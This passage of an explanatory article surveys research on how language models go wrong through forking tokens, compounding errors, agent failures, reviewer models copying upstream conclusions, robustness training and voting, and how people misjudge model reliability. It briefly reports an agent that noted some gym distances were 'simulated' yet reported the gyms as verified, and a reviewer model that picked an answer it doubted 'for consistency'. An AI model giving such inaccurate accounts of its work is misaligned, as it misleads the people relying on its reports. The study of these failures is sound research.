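(The paper prints $1-\prod_t h_t$, presumably by mistake, since this would rise along the text instead of falling.) Even a 2 percent risk at each of 100 tokens leaves only a 13 percent chance of survival.

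| Task | Answers with a sudden change | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Following a coin through several flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA, multiple-choice maths | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K, school maths | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, combining several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| Writing a story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

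The coin task shows why both measures are useful. None of its answers changed course suddenly, but the low survival means that many alternative words would have led to different answers.

These figures may exaggerate the effect. The paper describes weighting each sampled text by its probability, but sampling already produces probable texts more often. Weighting them again lets a few texts dominate the result, which could create jumps that a simple count would not show. Each task also had only about 30 questions, except HotpotQA, which had more.

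A fork can occur where neither token is a mistake in itself. In a maths problem with the answer 21, one fork was a choice between an opening bracket and the word "by". The bracket led mostly to $3,528 and "by" led mostly to $504, both of which are wrong. The right answer had been the most probable one at the start but had disappeared along the way.

### Cheaper ways to find forks

The full method used about a million tokens per answer. It also needs token probabilities and a way to make the model continue a partly written answer, which not every commercial service offers. A cheaper signal is entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible next tokens:

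$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w)$$

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit. If one has a probability of 99 percent and the other 1 percent, the entropy is 0.08 bits. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that a minority of tokens in written reasoning have high entropy and called them forking tokens. According to *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026), about 20 percent of tokens are forking tokens, and most of these are connectives such as "wait" and "thus".

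High entropy is a poor substitute for resampling. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model that is unsure whether to write "company" or "company's", a choice that doesn't affect the answer. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10 percent of high-entropy tokens had a role in planning the solution. Entropy also misses a wrong word that the model picks with near certainty. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that researchers still disagree about what entropy captures.

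*Reasoning Pattern Matters* therefore uses entropy only to shortlist tokens, then substitutes other tokens and resamples. Lin and colleagues skipped the shortlist and used large-scale resampling to find what they call critical tokens, according to *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026).

Resampling needs its own noise floor, a measure of how much the answers vary by chance. With 30 samples on each side and an answer that occurs about half the time, the 95 percent margin on the difference is about 25 percentage points. A tester who checks 100 positions at the usual 5 percent threshold should also expect about five false alarms. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) adds that feeding a partial answer back to a model may not exactly restore its earlier state, and that the studies it reviews don't control for this. As with edited prompts, the control is to repeat the sampling with nothing changed,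 which here means resampling twice from the original token.

### Finding the turning point in an agent's work

An agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running commands, and reading the results. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the resampling idea to 47 failed attempts by a Qwen3.6 agent to fix software. They restored the computer to its state at various steps, let the agent continue many times from each one, and measured where its chance of success fell. This took an average of 331 continuations per attempt.

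They also asked four OpenAI models to read each attempt and mark the first mistake. At 66 percent of the marked steps, the measured chance of success did not fall, and only 7 of 162 marks were in the interval with the largest drop. A human annotator did little better, as the chance of success did not fall at 5 of the 10 steps the researchers could check.

The 66 percent is probably too high. Shen and colleagues often had only 16 continuations on each side of a marked step. With so few, they would miss a true fall from 55 to 45 percent about a third of the time. Still, some of the marked steps were probably real mistakes that the agent usually repaired. A reader can see that a step is wrong but can't see whether the rest of the work depends on it.

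### The compounding-error argument

If every word can go wrong and errors carry forward, long outputs may seem hopeless. The best-known version of this argument comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, called models that write one token after another "doomed". Let $e$ be the chance that any token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

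$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If each step has a 1 percent chance of error, a 100-step output is error-free 37 percent of the time, and a 1,000-step output almost never is. LeCun wrote on his slide that this can't be fixed without a major redesign. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the "doomed" claim in September 2025.

The arithmetic is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

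The repair assumption matters most. Suppose the model catches and repairs nine in ten errors immediately. The rate of lasting errors falls to 0.1 percent, and 100 steps succeed 90 percent of the time. But this only postpones the decline, because the remaining errors are still permanent. Miranda suggests a different model, in which the text can return to the right track at any later step. If the chance of an error is $e$ and the chance of repair at each step is $r$, the share of texts on the right track settles at

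$$\frac{r}{e+r}$$

At that level, as many texts recover as go wrong at each step. With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.09$, the share stays at 90 percent however long the text gets.

| Assumption, with a 1% error rate per step | Right after 100 steps | Right after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 37% | 0.004% |
| Nine in ten errors repaired at once, the rest permanent | 90% | 37% |
| Any uncorrected error has a 9% chance of repair at each step | 90% | 90% |

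A test of 100 steps can't distinguish the last two rows, so success on medium-length tasks is weak evidence about much longer ones.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) questions the constant error rate instead. It argues that only a few key tokens carry most of the risk. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key,

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens, each with a 1 percent chance of error, and every other token has a 0.001 percent chance. The whole text will then be correct 81 percent of the time. This model fits ordinary prose much better, since most words there could change harmlessly, but the chance of a correct text still falls with length if longer texts contain more key tokens.

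### Does the risk stay the same?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent's risk of failure is roughly constant for each minute the task would take a person. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success. Ord has since withdrawn this idea and concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on, according to Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026).

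Zhao shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't settle the question. Suppose half the tasks have a 0.1 percent risk of failure at each step and the other half have a 5 percent risk. The average risk is 2.55 percent at the start. After 100 steps, the average among attempts still on track is 0.13 percent, because almost all of them are on the easier tasks. The average falls even though the risk within each task stays the same.

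In four experiments with two open-weight reasoning models, Zhao compared accuracy on the same first steps in shorter and longer tasks. In each experiment, accuracy was lower when the task was twice as long. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect, so this is partly a problem with long inputs. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the risk accelerates during long runs. Because the evidence is mixed, testers should measure success at the length they need instead of extrapolating from shorter tasks.

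### Do models repair their own mistakes?

Early evidence suggested that language models often make further false claims to support a wrong answer. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues wrote questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly, then supported their answers with false claims. When asked about these claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67 percent of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87 percent, so both models often had the knowledge to reject the claims they had made.

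*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how a model's past errors affect its later answers. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. They scored each addition separately, so a model didn't lose points just because the previous total was wrong.

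When models ran without reasoning mode, their accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they still did worse after one with errors. Telling models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

Self-conditioning matters because it makes recovery from an error less likely. It doesn't lower the probability of a correct text in LeCun's formula, because the formula already counts a text as lost at its first error.

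Qwen3 models in reasoning mode didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer to the earlier answers, so they may have avoided the errors rather than corrected them. Removing the history also helped models without reasoning mode.

Reasoning also allowed much longer calculations within one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5. With a 1 percent error rate per step and no repairs, accuracy would fall below 80 percent after 22 steps. Under the same formula, GPT-5's result implies an error rate of about 0.01 percent per step. So the formula allows long, accurate outputs, but only if errors are very rare or frequently repaired.

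Models repair their mistakes less often on realistic tasks. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs by agents built on models such as Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. After a first mistake, the agents still completed the task in 30.5 percent of runs, and in 38.5 percent they never detected the mistake. Software agents recovered more often because failed tests and error messages exposed problems they had missed in their reasoning. Agents operating a computer often noticed a mistake but did not recover from it.

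A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong when the previous step was wrong. This is strong evidence that errors are not independent, but the earlier error does not cause all of the increase, because hard tasks produce clusters of errors anyway.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude examine 95 failed runs in which several agents worked together. In 72 percent of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but the agents rarely acted on it. One agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch errors in time. The typical error entered less than a fifth of the way through the run, which suggests looking for errors in the early steps.

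### When only the conclusion changes

A wrong word can also carry forward from one model to another. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (September 2026), Gong, Zhang and colleagues tested a common arrangement in which one model drafts an answer and a second model reviews it using its own evidence. They chose questions that the second model had answered correctly from the evidence alone. Then they took a draft with the right answer and replaced only its final answer line and at most one sentence stating the conclusion, so the rest of the reasoning still supported the right answer.

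The table shows how many correct answers the second model lost. LBMusique and HotpotQA require it to combine facts from several passages, and BIRD requires it to write database queries.

| Second model | LBMusique | HotpotQA | BIRD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 of 48 | 9 of 81 | 1 of 33 | 22 of 162 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13 of 51 | 10 of 80 | 0 of 38 | 23 of 169 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3 of 49 | 2 of 83 | 0 of 42 | 5 of 174 |
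| Total | 28 of 148 | 21 of 244 | 1 of 113 | 50 of 505 |

Reversing a conclusion in the draft made the models get about one answer in ten wrong. They got all 505 right with the unedited drafts, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the effect varied widely. Kimi K2.6 got only 3 percent wrong, and database queries were almost unaffected. None of the three models is among the strongest current ones.

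Ordinary mistakes had a similar effect. Across five models and five benchmarks, 297 of 2,667 answers that the second model could get right alone became wrong when it saw an unedited draft. In 77 of the 82 cases that the researchers checked, it had adopted the draft's wrong answer rather than making a different error. One question asked whether Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter was from the US. DeepSeek V3.2 cited evidence that Wang was born in Hong Kong, wrote that the draft "oddly picks Wayne Wang", and then chose Wang "for consistency".

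Step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably prevent this, and neither did letting the second model answer before it saw the draft. So a reviewer that can see the first model's conclusion isn't an independent check.

### What to inspect

It helps to start checking where the text first commits to an answer. In the actress example, everything after "Mia" depended on that name. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes the same pattern in research agents, where an early wrong candidate answer can go uncorrected through several later checks. It also found reports that supported a correct final answer with incorrect evidence, so a correct conclusion doesn't make the rest of the text safe to reuse.

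The next things to check are the names, dates and numbers that later sentences rely on. Bigelow and colleagues point out that a model that writes "the current year is 2021" may go on to name Queen Elizabeth as the British head of state. Numbers need checking together with their units and the calculation that produced them. In one physics question, GPT-3.5 wrote out an equation whose result was 8.9 m/s² and then gave the answer as 9.8 m/s². The digit "9" had a probability of 54 percent, against 29 percent for the correct "8", possibly because 9.8 m/s² is the familiar value for gravity on Earth.

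Negations are worth checking just as carefully, because if the model leaves out a "not", the following sentences may build on the reversed claim. None of these studies measured how often negations act as forks.

You can check a suspicious word by looking it up in a source or asking about it in a new conversation that doesn't contain the draft. If it is wrong, the fix is to correct it, delete everything after it, and have the model write the rest again, because later sentences may depend on the error even if they don't repeat it.

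Reading an output won't reveal a fork at a bracket or another ordinary-looking token. When the answer matters, you can run the whole question several times from the start and compare the names, numbers and conclusions. If they differ, no single run can be relied on. Matching answers can still be wrong, as the consistent errors on the Alice puzzle show.

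## Making a system less sensitive to the wrong words

A repair should fit the cause of the failure. If a grading error or chance explains a flip, the model needs no repair. For each of the other causes, the table gives a remedy to try first and how that remedy usually fails.

| Cause | Remedy | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Typos or stray characters | Correct the text before the model reads it | The correction changes a decisive word |
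| Harmless rewording changes the answer | Train on reworded examples, or vote over several wordings | The model learns to ignore decisive words, or every wording produces the same error |
| The model relies on a wrong cue | Train on minimal pairs that separate the cue from the fact | The model learns only the kind of edit in the training pairs |
| The model gives a fact too little weight | State the fact in the prompt | Somebody has to know which fact matters |
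| The model lacks the knowledge | Supply it, or use another model | Rewording and voting add no knowledge |

### Training on edited examples

The simplest training repair is data augmentation, in which developers train the model on both the original examples and edited copies that keep the original labels. Xu and colleagues did this with single-word swaps, choosing some new words at random and using the gradient to find others likely to cause an error. In two BERT-type classifiers, the swaps raised $\rho$, the share of sentence-word pairs that can't flip the label, by about 14 percent. They also cut the success rate of the one-word attack by 30 and 21 percent. But a random word can change the correct label, and a model that learns to keep its answer anyway becomes under-sensitive. Neither measure would reveal this, because both count only flips.

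Adversarial training uses the most damaging edits instead of random ones. The developer searches for an edit that fools the current model, trains on it, and then searches again because the model has changed. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues judged this too slow for their experiments. They also note that when Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a model on edits from a quick search, a slower search could still find edits that fooled it.

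Neither method can cover every edit. When Jia and colleagues let each word of a film review change to any of a few similar words, the median review had 10³¹ possible versions. Certified training covers all of them at once by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers.

Suppose a model scores a two-word review as $2a + 3b$, where the numbers $a$ and $b$ represent the words and a positive score means a positive review. If the allowed replacements put $a$ between 0.6 and 1.0 and $b$ between −0.3 and 0.1, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.6 + 3 × (−0.3) = 0.3. Every combination therefore scores as positive, and there is no need to test each one. In a neural network, the same calculation runs layer by layer, with the ranges from one layer giving the ranges for the next. The final ranges may be too wide because they can include combinations of values that no real sentence produces. The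 method can then fail to certify a model that classifies every version correctly.

During training, the developer minimises a mixture of the ordinary loss $f$ and the upper limit $u$ on the loss over all allowed versions:

$$(1-\lambda)\,f + \lambda\,u$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to the worst case. Jia and colleagues report these results for a small network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative:

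| Training | Accuracy on unedited reviews | Accuracy after a search for damaging words | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Augmentation | – | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |

A better search might lower the 75.0 percent, but it is guaranteed not to fall below 74.2. Certified training provides this guarantee but lowers accuracy on ordinary reviews by eight points. Augmentation came much closer to certified training on a task with shorter texts, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It reached 68.5 percent under attack on that task, compared with 75.0 percent for certified training.

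The guarantee depends on the list of allowed words. If the list treats two words as synonyms when swapping them should change the model's answer, the certificate proves that the answer will stay the same. Jia and colleagues showed how easily this could happen when they considered giving all similar words the same representation. Linking each word to its neighbours, and those to theirs, put 19,122 of 50,000 words into one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

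### Why certification has barely reached large models

Interval bounds get looser as they pass through more calculations, and they require access to the model's weights. They also work better for models that pick a label than for models that write text. For large models, researchers mostly use randomized smoothing, which needs only the model's answers. It makes many copies of a text, hides a random selection of words in each, and takes the model's most common answer across the copies.

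A changed word can affect only the copies in which it is visible. If a text has $n$ words, each copy shows $s$ of them and an attacker changes $d$, the share of copies that show a changed word is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s}\bigg/\binom{n}{s}$$

If each copy shows 5 of the 20 words, one changed word appears in 25 percent of the copies. Even if all those votes switched, a label with more than 75 percent of the vote would still win against a single rival. With two changed words, 45 percent of the copies show at least one of them, so the label needs about 95 percent. With three, the share is 60 percent, so even a unanimous vote could be overturned.

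*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of this to GPT-3.5 with 1,000 copies of each text. Its certificates covered an average of 1.6 changed words in film reviews, 3.5 in news articles and 1.2 in school maths problems. These figures may be too high. The proof requires that hidden words have no influence on the copy, but the method fills the gaps with words similar to the hidden ones, so a changed word could still affect the copy even when it is hidden.

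In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) point out that a vote over edited copies will also be poor if the model handles them badly. They propose measuring how far random edits shift the model's scores on average and subtracting that shift. For example, if typos lower the log-odds of "yes" by about 1 on every question, adding 1 back helps. But a single correction can't fix a task where typos raise the log-odds on some questions and lower them on others, and Zhou and colleagues found tasks where the correction didn't help. They also cite a 2025 study of 52 tasks in which fine-tuning language models on varied prompts brought no consistent gain in robustness.

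### Learning to ignore too much

Chen and colleagues tested whether training a model to ignore synonym swaps also makes it ignore changes to words that determine the answer. They used BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and attacked it by swapping in synonyms, which should not change the answer, and antonyms, which usually should.

| Training | Accuracy | Fooled by synonyms | Fooled by antonyms |
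|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Random synonyms (SAFER) | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Adversarial (A2T) | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| Both kinds of edit | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

Training on random synonyms reduced over-sensitivity by more than two-thirds but made the model more under-sensitive. Accuracy barely changed, so an ordinary benchmark would not have shown either effect. The synonym attack could replace any number of words and the antonym attack only one, so the two failure rates can't be compared.

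Chen and colleagues explain the trade-off by how close together words are in the model's internal representation. The model may represent "employers" and "employee" with similar numbers, even though swapping one for the other can change the correct answer. Training the model to give the same answer to all nearby inputs will then also train it to ignore some edits that should change its answer.

Adversarial training avoided this trade-off in this test, reducing synonym failures without increasing antonym failures. On a second task, judging whether two questions are duplicates, it reduced both kinds of failure for BERT, but antonym failures rose slightly for a related model, RoBERTa.

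The method in the last row, Balanced Adversarial Training, uses both kinds of edit. For each sentence $x$, it creates a synonym version $x_f$ and an antonym version $x_o$, then adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\max\big(0,\; d(x, x_f) + m - d(x, x_o)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the model's representations and $m$ is a margin, set to 1. If the synonym version is at distance 0.3 and the antonym version at 0.4, the penalty is 0.9. Moving them to 0.1 and 0.9 reduces the penalty to 0.2. The model learns to keep the synonym version close and push the antonym version away.

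This cut antonym failures from 57.5 to 34.3 percent, but it was less effective against synonyms than training on synonyms alone. Like every method that generates its edits automatically, it also produces some antonym edits that leave the right answer unchanged, and pushing those versions away teaches the model to be over-sensitive. The training and test edits came from the same kinds of word list, so the improvement may not extend to a changed number or an unstated requirement.

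### Consistency training

More recent work applies the same idea to chatbots, often without labelled answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines consistency training as minimising the average distance between a model's outputs for two versions, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, of an input $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d\big(f(x,\tau_1),\, f(x,\tau_2)\big)\big]$$

A model that answers "yes" to everything gets a perfect score of zero, so training also needs something to keep the answers correct, usually the model's own answer to the clean prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on such answers made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to follow irrelevant cues, such as a user's mistaken opinion.

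*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) instead trains the model on its own majority answer across several wordings of a prompt. This improved both agreement and answer quality on 11 datasets, including with prompt formats not used in training. The method suits a model that is usually right but unstable. Where the majority answer is wrong, it would make the error more consistent.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, October 2026) is the most careful test so far. It compares four methods on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The cue was a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". One method matches written answers, another internal activations, a third attention patterns (from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, 2026), and the fourth the rate at which the model gives the suggested answer.

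All four methods made the models follow wrong hints less often, but correct hints lost about as much influence. This doesn't count heavily against the methods, because a hint gives no reasons, and a model that can't answer the question without it may have no way to check it. The training made the models rely less on hints without making them better at distinguishing correct hints from wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues didn't test decisive facts, so we don't know whether those lose influence too.

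The position of the hint also mattered. Training had always put the hint before the question. When it came at the very end of the prompt, the methods that match activations and attention reduced how often the model followed a wrong hint by less than a tenth. Training on written answers with hints in several positions helped when the hint came at the end, but on Llama it halved the benefit when the hint came before the question.

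Part of Gemma's apparent success after training on answer rates came from a preference for option D, which it chose on 54 percent of questions without any hint. A model that favours D will seem to resist hints for A, B or C.

The training also left the original mechanism in place. A few attention components carry a hint's influence to the answer. When Gupta and colleagues reset these components to their values without the hint, they corrected 60 to 91 percent of the remaining hint-induced errors, about the same share as before training. The models are small and answered with only a letter, so larger ones may behave differently. But Gupta and colleagues cite a similar result for two reasoning models with 32 billion weights, which agreed less often with correct suggestions after comparable training.

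### Training on minimal pairs

To teach a model when a word matters, its training data should include cases where changing the word changes the answer. *COFFEQA* (2026) creates these cases by having a language model rewrite a passage to support a different answer, leaving everything else unchanged. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) similarly edits text to change its label, for example by replacing "fantastic" and "amazing" in a restaurant review with "terrible" and "awful".

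These pairs train a model to detect facts stated in the text. They are less suited to fixing failures like those on CORE-100, where the model has to infer that a couch is too heavy to carry.

Mixing the data is not always enough. Gupta and colleagues tried two kinds of training target that took account of whether the hint was right, but both mostly weakened the repair instead of making it selective. They cite a more successful 2026 study that made the hint correct half the time and used reinforcement learning to reward right answers in both cases. Its models kept their performance when the hint was right. In another benchmark they cite, training on preferences between answers taught a model when to accept persuasion, while training it to imitate the same target answers did not. Rewarding the right answer in both halves of a pair therefore looks more promising than showing examples of it,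 but the evidence is limited.

The test must include cases where the text contradicts the answer the model would usually give. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 examples with worked explanations. When the prompt agreed with common knowledge, the tuned and untuned models all scored about 90 percent or more, so those questions could not show whether the training had helped.

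### Voting over several wordings

People who can't retrain a model can ask the question in several wordings and take the most common answer. If each answer has an independent 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least three of five are right is

$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 \approx 0.94$$

The gain depends on how independent the errors are. In every row of the table, a single answer is right 80 percent of the time, but the errors fall on different questions. For simplicity, each question has only two possible answers.

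| Chance of a right answer | One answer | Vote of five | Very large vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every question | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| 95% on three-quarters of questions, 35% on the rest | 80% | 81% | 75% |
| 100% on four-fifths of questions, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the middle row, a vote over many answers does worse than a single answer, because it removes the occasional right answers to the hard questions. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that a vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that for a two-way choice, as the number of votes grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that a shared cause has pushed the voters' accuracy below one half.

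This is why voting can't fix the error on the car wash question. A tester could write "50 metres away", "a minute's walk away" and "just down the road", but all three suggest walking. If each wording gives "walk" a 73 percent chance, a majority vote across five wordings will produce "walk" almost nine times in ten. Voting therefore makes the error more frequent and makes it look better supported.

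In tests, different models' errors overlap a great deal. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5. The comparison is somewhat unfair to voting because weaker models had equal votes. Still, at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and voting could not identify which one. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates that if models are 80 percent accurate and their errors are as correlated as is typical for open-weight models from different families, 21 to 90 percent of a single model's error would remain even with unlimited voters.

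Asking for different methods may not help either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gave each attempt at a competition maths problem a different strategy, such as working backwards, and found no benefit over ordinary voting. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting made small models less likely to answer correctly on most of the hard science questions tested.

Agreement among repeated answers is still some evidence that the majority answer is right, but it is far from certain. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, analysed repeated answers from the GPT-4.1 family to hard science and maths questions. When agreement was high, the majority answer was right 42 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the model and the test, which was better than the average accuracy across all questions. Voting works best when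 a tester has already found that harmless rewordings cause scattered errors and that most wordings give the right answer.

### Restating, correcting and reasoning

When a model gives a fact too little weight, the most direct fix is to state the fact in the prompt. On CORE-100, spelling out the requirement helped considerably, while general instructions to list the conditions or think step by step mostly didn't. A business that knows which facts are decisive can add them to prompts automatically, for example by including "the customer's car must be at the destination" with every car wash booking. Adding such facts where they don't apply will make the model too cautious.

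Asking the model to restate the decisive fact is less reliable, because the model may pick the wrong fact or restate the familiar version of a riddle. But the user can check the restatement and correct any error before asking for the answer.

Spelling correction suits systems that fail on typos. Correcting the text before the model reads it is better, since replacing damaged tokens inside the network recovered only part of the loss. The danger is that the corrector picks the wrong word with high confidence. In "the car is noe at the car wash", "noe" could be "now" or "not", and the answer may depend on which. A safe corrector leaves numbers and names alone and asks the user when two corrections would mean different things.

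More reasoning usually reduces errors, though in Brittlebench it barely reduced the harm from typos. When a reasoning model does make a mistake, however, a second run is more likely to give the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off and measured how often two wrong answers to one problem matched. For the 32-billion-weight model on a set of maths problems, reasoning raised the rate from 30 to 49 percent. Reasoning is still worth using, because across all tests it reduced the share of problems on which the models were right less than half the time from 37 to 14 percent.

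### Testing again after the repair

After any repair, the tester should run both harmless and decisive edits on new examples and compare the results with those from before the repair. If fewer harmless edits change the model's answer but the model also misses more decisive edits, the repair has only made the model less responsive to words in general.

Some of the new examples should differ from the training data in more than their subject. The tester can move the cue to another part of the prompt and use a kind of edit that was not in the training data. The tester can also count how often the model picks each option when there is no cue, which would have shown Gemma's preference for D.

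Developers should test the exact version they will deploy. Fine-tuning often stores its changes in a small separate file, which developers later merge into the model's rounded weights. Gupta and colleagues found that merging changed the results of 48 of their 51 trained versions by more than the tolerance they had set in advance. Further training on harmless, unrelated instructions also made the models follow hints more often again, so developers should repeat the tests after every update.

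## Deciding how far to trust a fluent system

Tests cover only a small part of the work people will give a system, so anyone deciding whether to use it has to guess how it will do on the rest. Most people guess as they would about a colleague. If someone explains a difficult contract clearly, we assume they can also read the date on it. This works for people because the two skills nearly always go together, but a language model can explain the contract and still miss a "not" in its second clause. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls this mistake a fallacy of composition, in which people see strong performance on a narrow task and infer competence at untested ones.

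### What people infer from a right answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured this kind of guess. Survey participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, maths and logic puzzles.

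Two of the questions were nearly identical puzzles about soccer players who swap positions. People who saw a right answer to one became more confident of a right answer to the other. Llama 2 70B got the first right and the second wrong. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic.

Such guesses can make a more capable model worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user of the first model soon learns to give it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may give it all three kinds of problem. If each kind makes up a third of the work, a third of the answers will be wrong.

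To look for this effect in real models, the researchers trained a version of BERT on the survey to estimate people's confidence, then compared the estimates with the answers of eight models. If $b$ is the confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for a question is

$$y\,b + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how heavily misplaced confidence counts. A value of 1 suits a user who relies on the model whenever its confidence exceeds 50 percent, and a value of 99 suits one who requires 99 percent. Scores are scaled so that 1 is perfect. Of the eight models, GPT-4 had the best score at the 50 percent threshold, 0.569, but the worst at 99 percent, 0.379. Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, had the best score at 99 percent, 0.392.

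Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when the stakes are high. A gap of 0.013 is weak support for that, since it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and estimated confidence. The size of the scores is more informative. With $\alpha$ at 99, the score is almost entirely the average of $1-b$ over the questions a model got wrong, so a score near 0.38 means people's estimated confidence on those questions was a little over 60 percent. All eight models scored near this level, so people had little idea where any of them would fail.

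People may also assume that whatever is hard for them is hard for a machine. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 school maths problems. It got 82 percent right, compared with 67 percent for the average person, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. People asked to predict its answers still expected it to do worse on problems people find hard, though this effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's answers.

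Experience corrected this only partly. In a second experiment, participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to a person or to the AI and saw the result each time. The AI succeeded on 66 percent of both easy and hard problems, while people succeeded on 78 percent of the easy ones and 23 percent of the hard ones. The best policy was to give the easy problems to the person and the hard ones to the AI, but 34 percent of participants ended up giving the AI both kinds when it had a name and a human style, compared with 15 percent when it appeared as a black box. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

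Too little trust can lead to more wrong answers than too much. With ten problems of each kind, splitting the work gives 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 when the AI does everything and 10.1 when people do. Dreyfuss and Raux also found unjustified distrust in a study of a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed participants wrong answers that parents had rated as equally useless. Later, 49 percent of those who saw errors a person might make chose a link to the chatbot, compared with 39 percent of those who saw strange errors. A bizarre mistake over one word is a good reason to test a system, but it is poor evidence of how well the system does other work.

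### Whether explanations help

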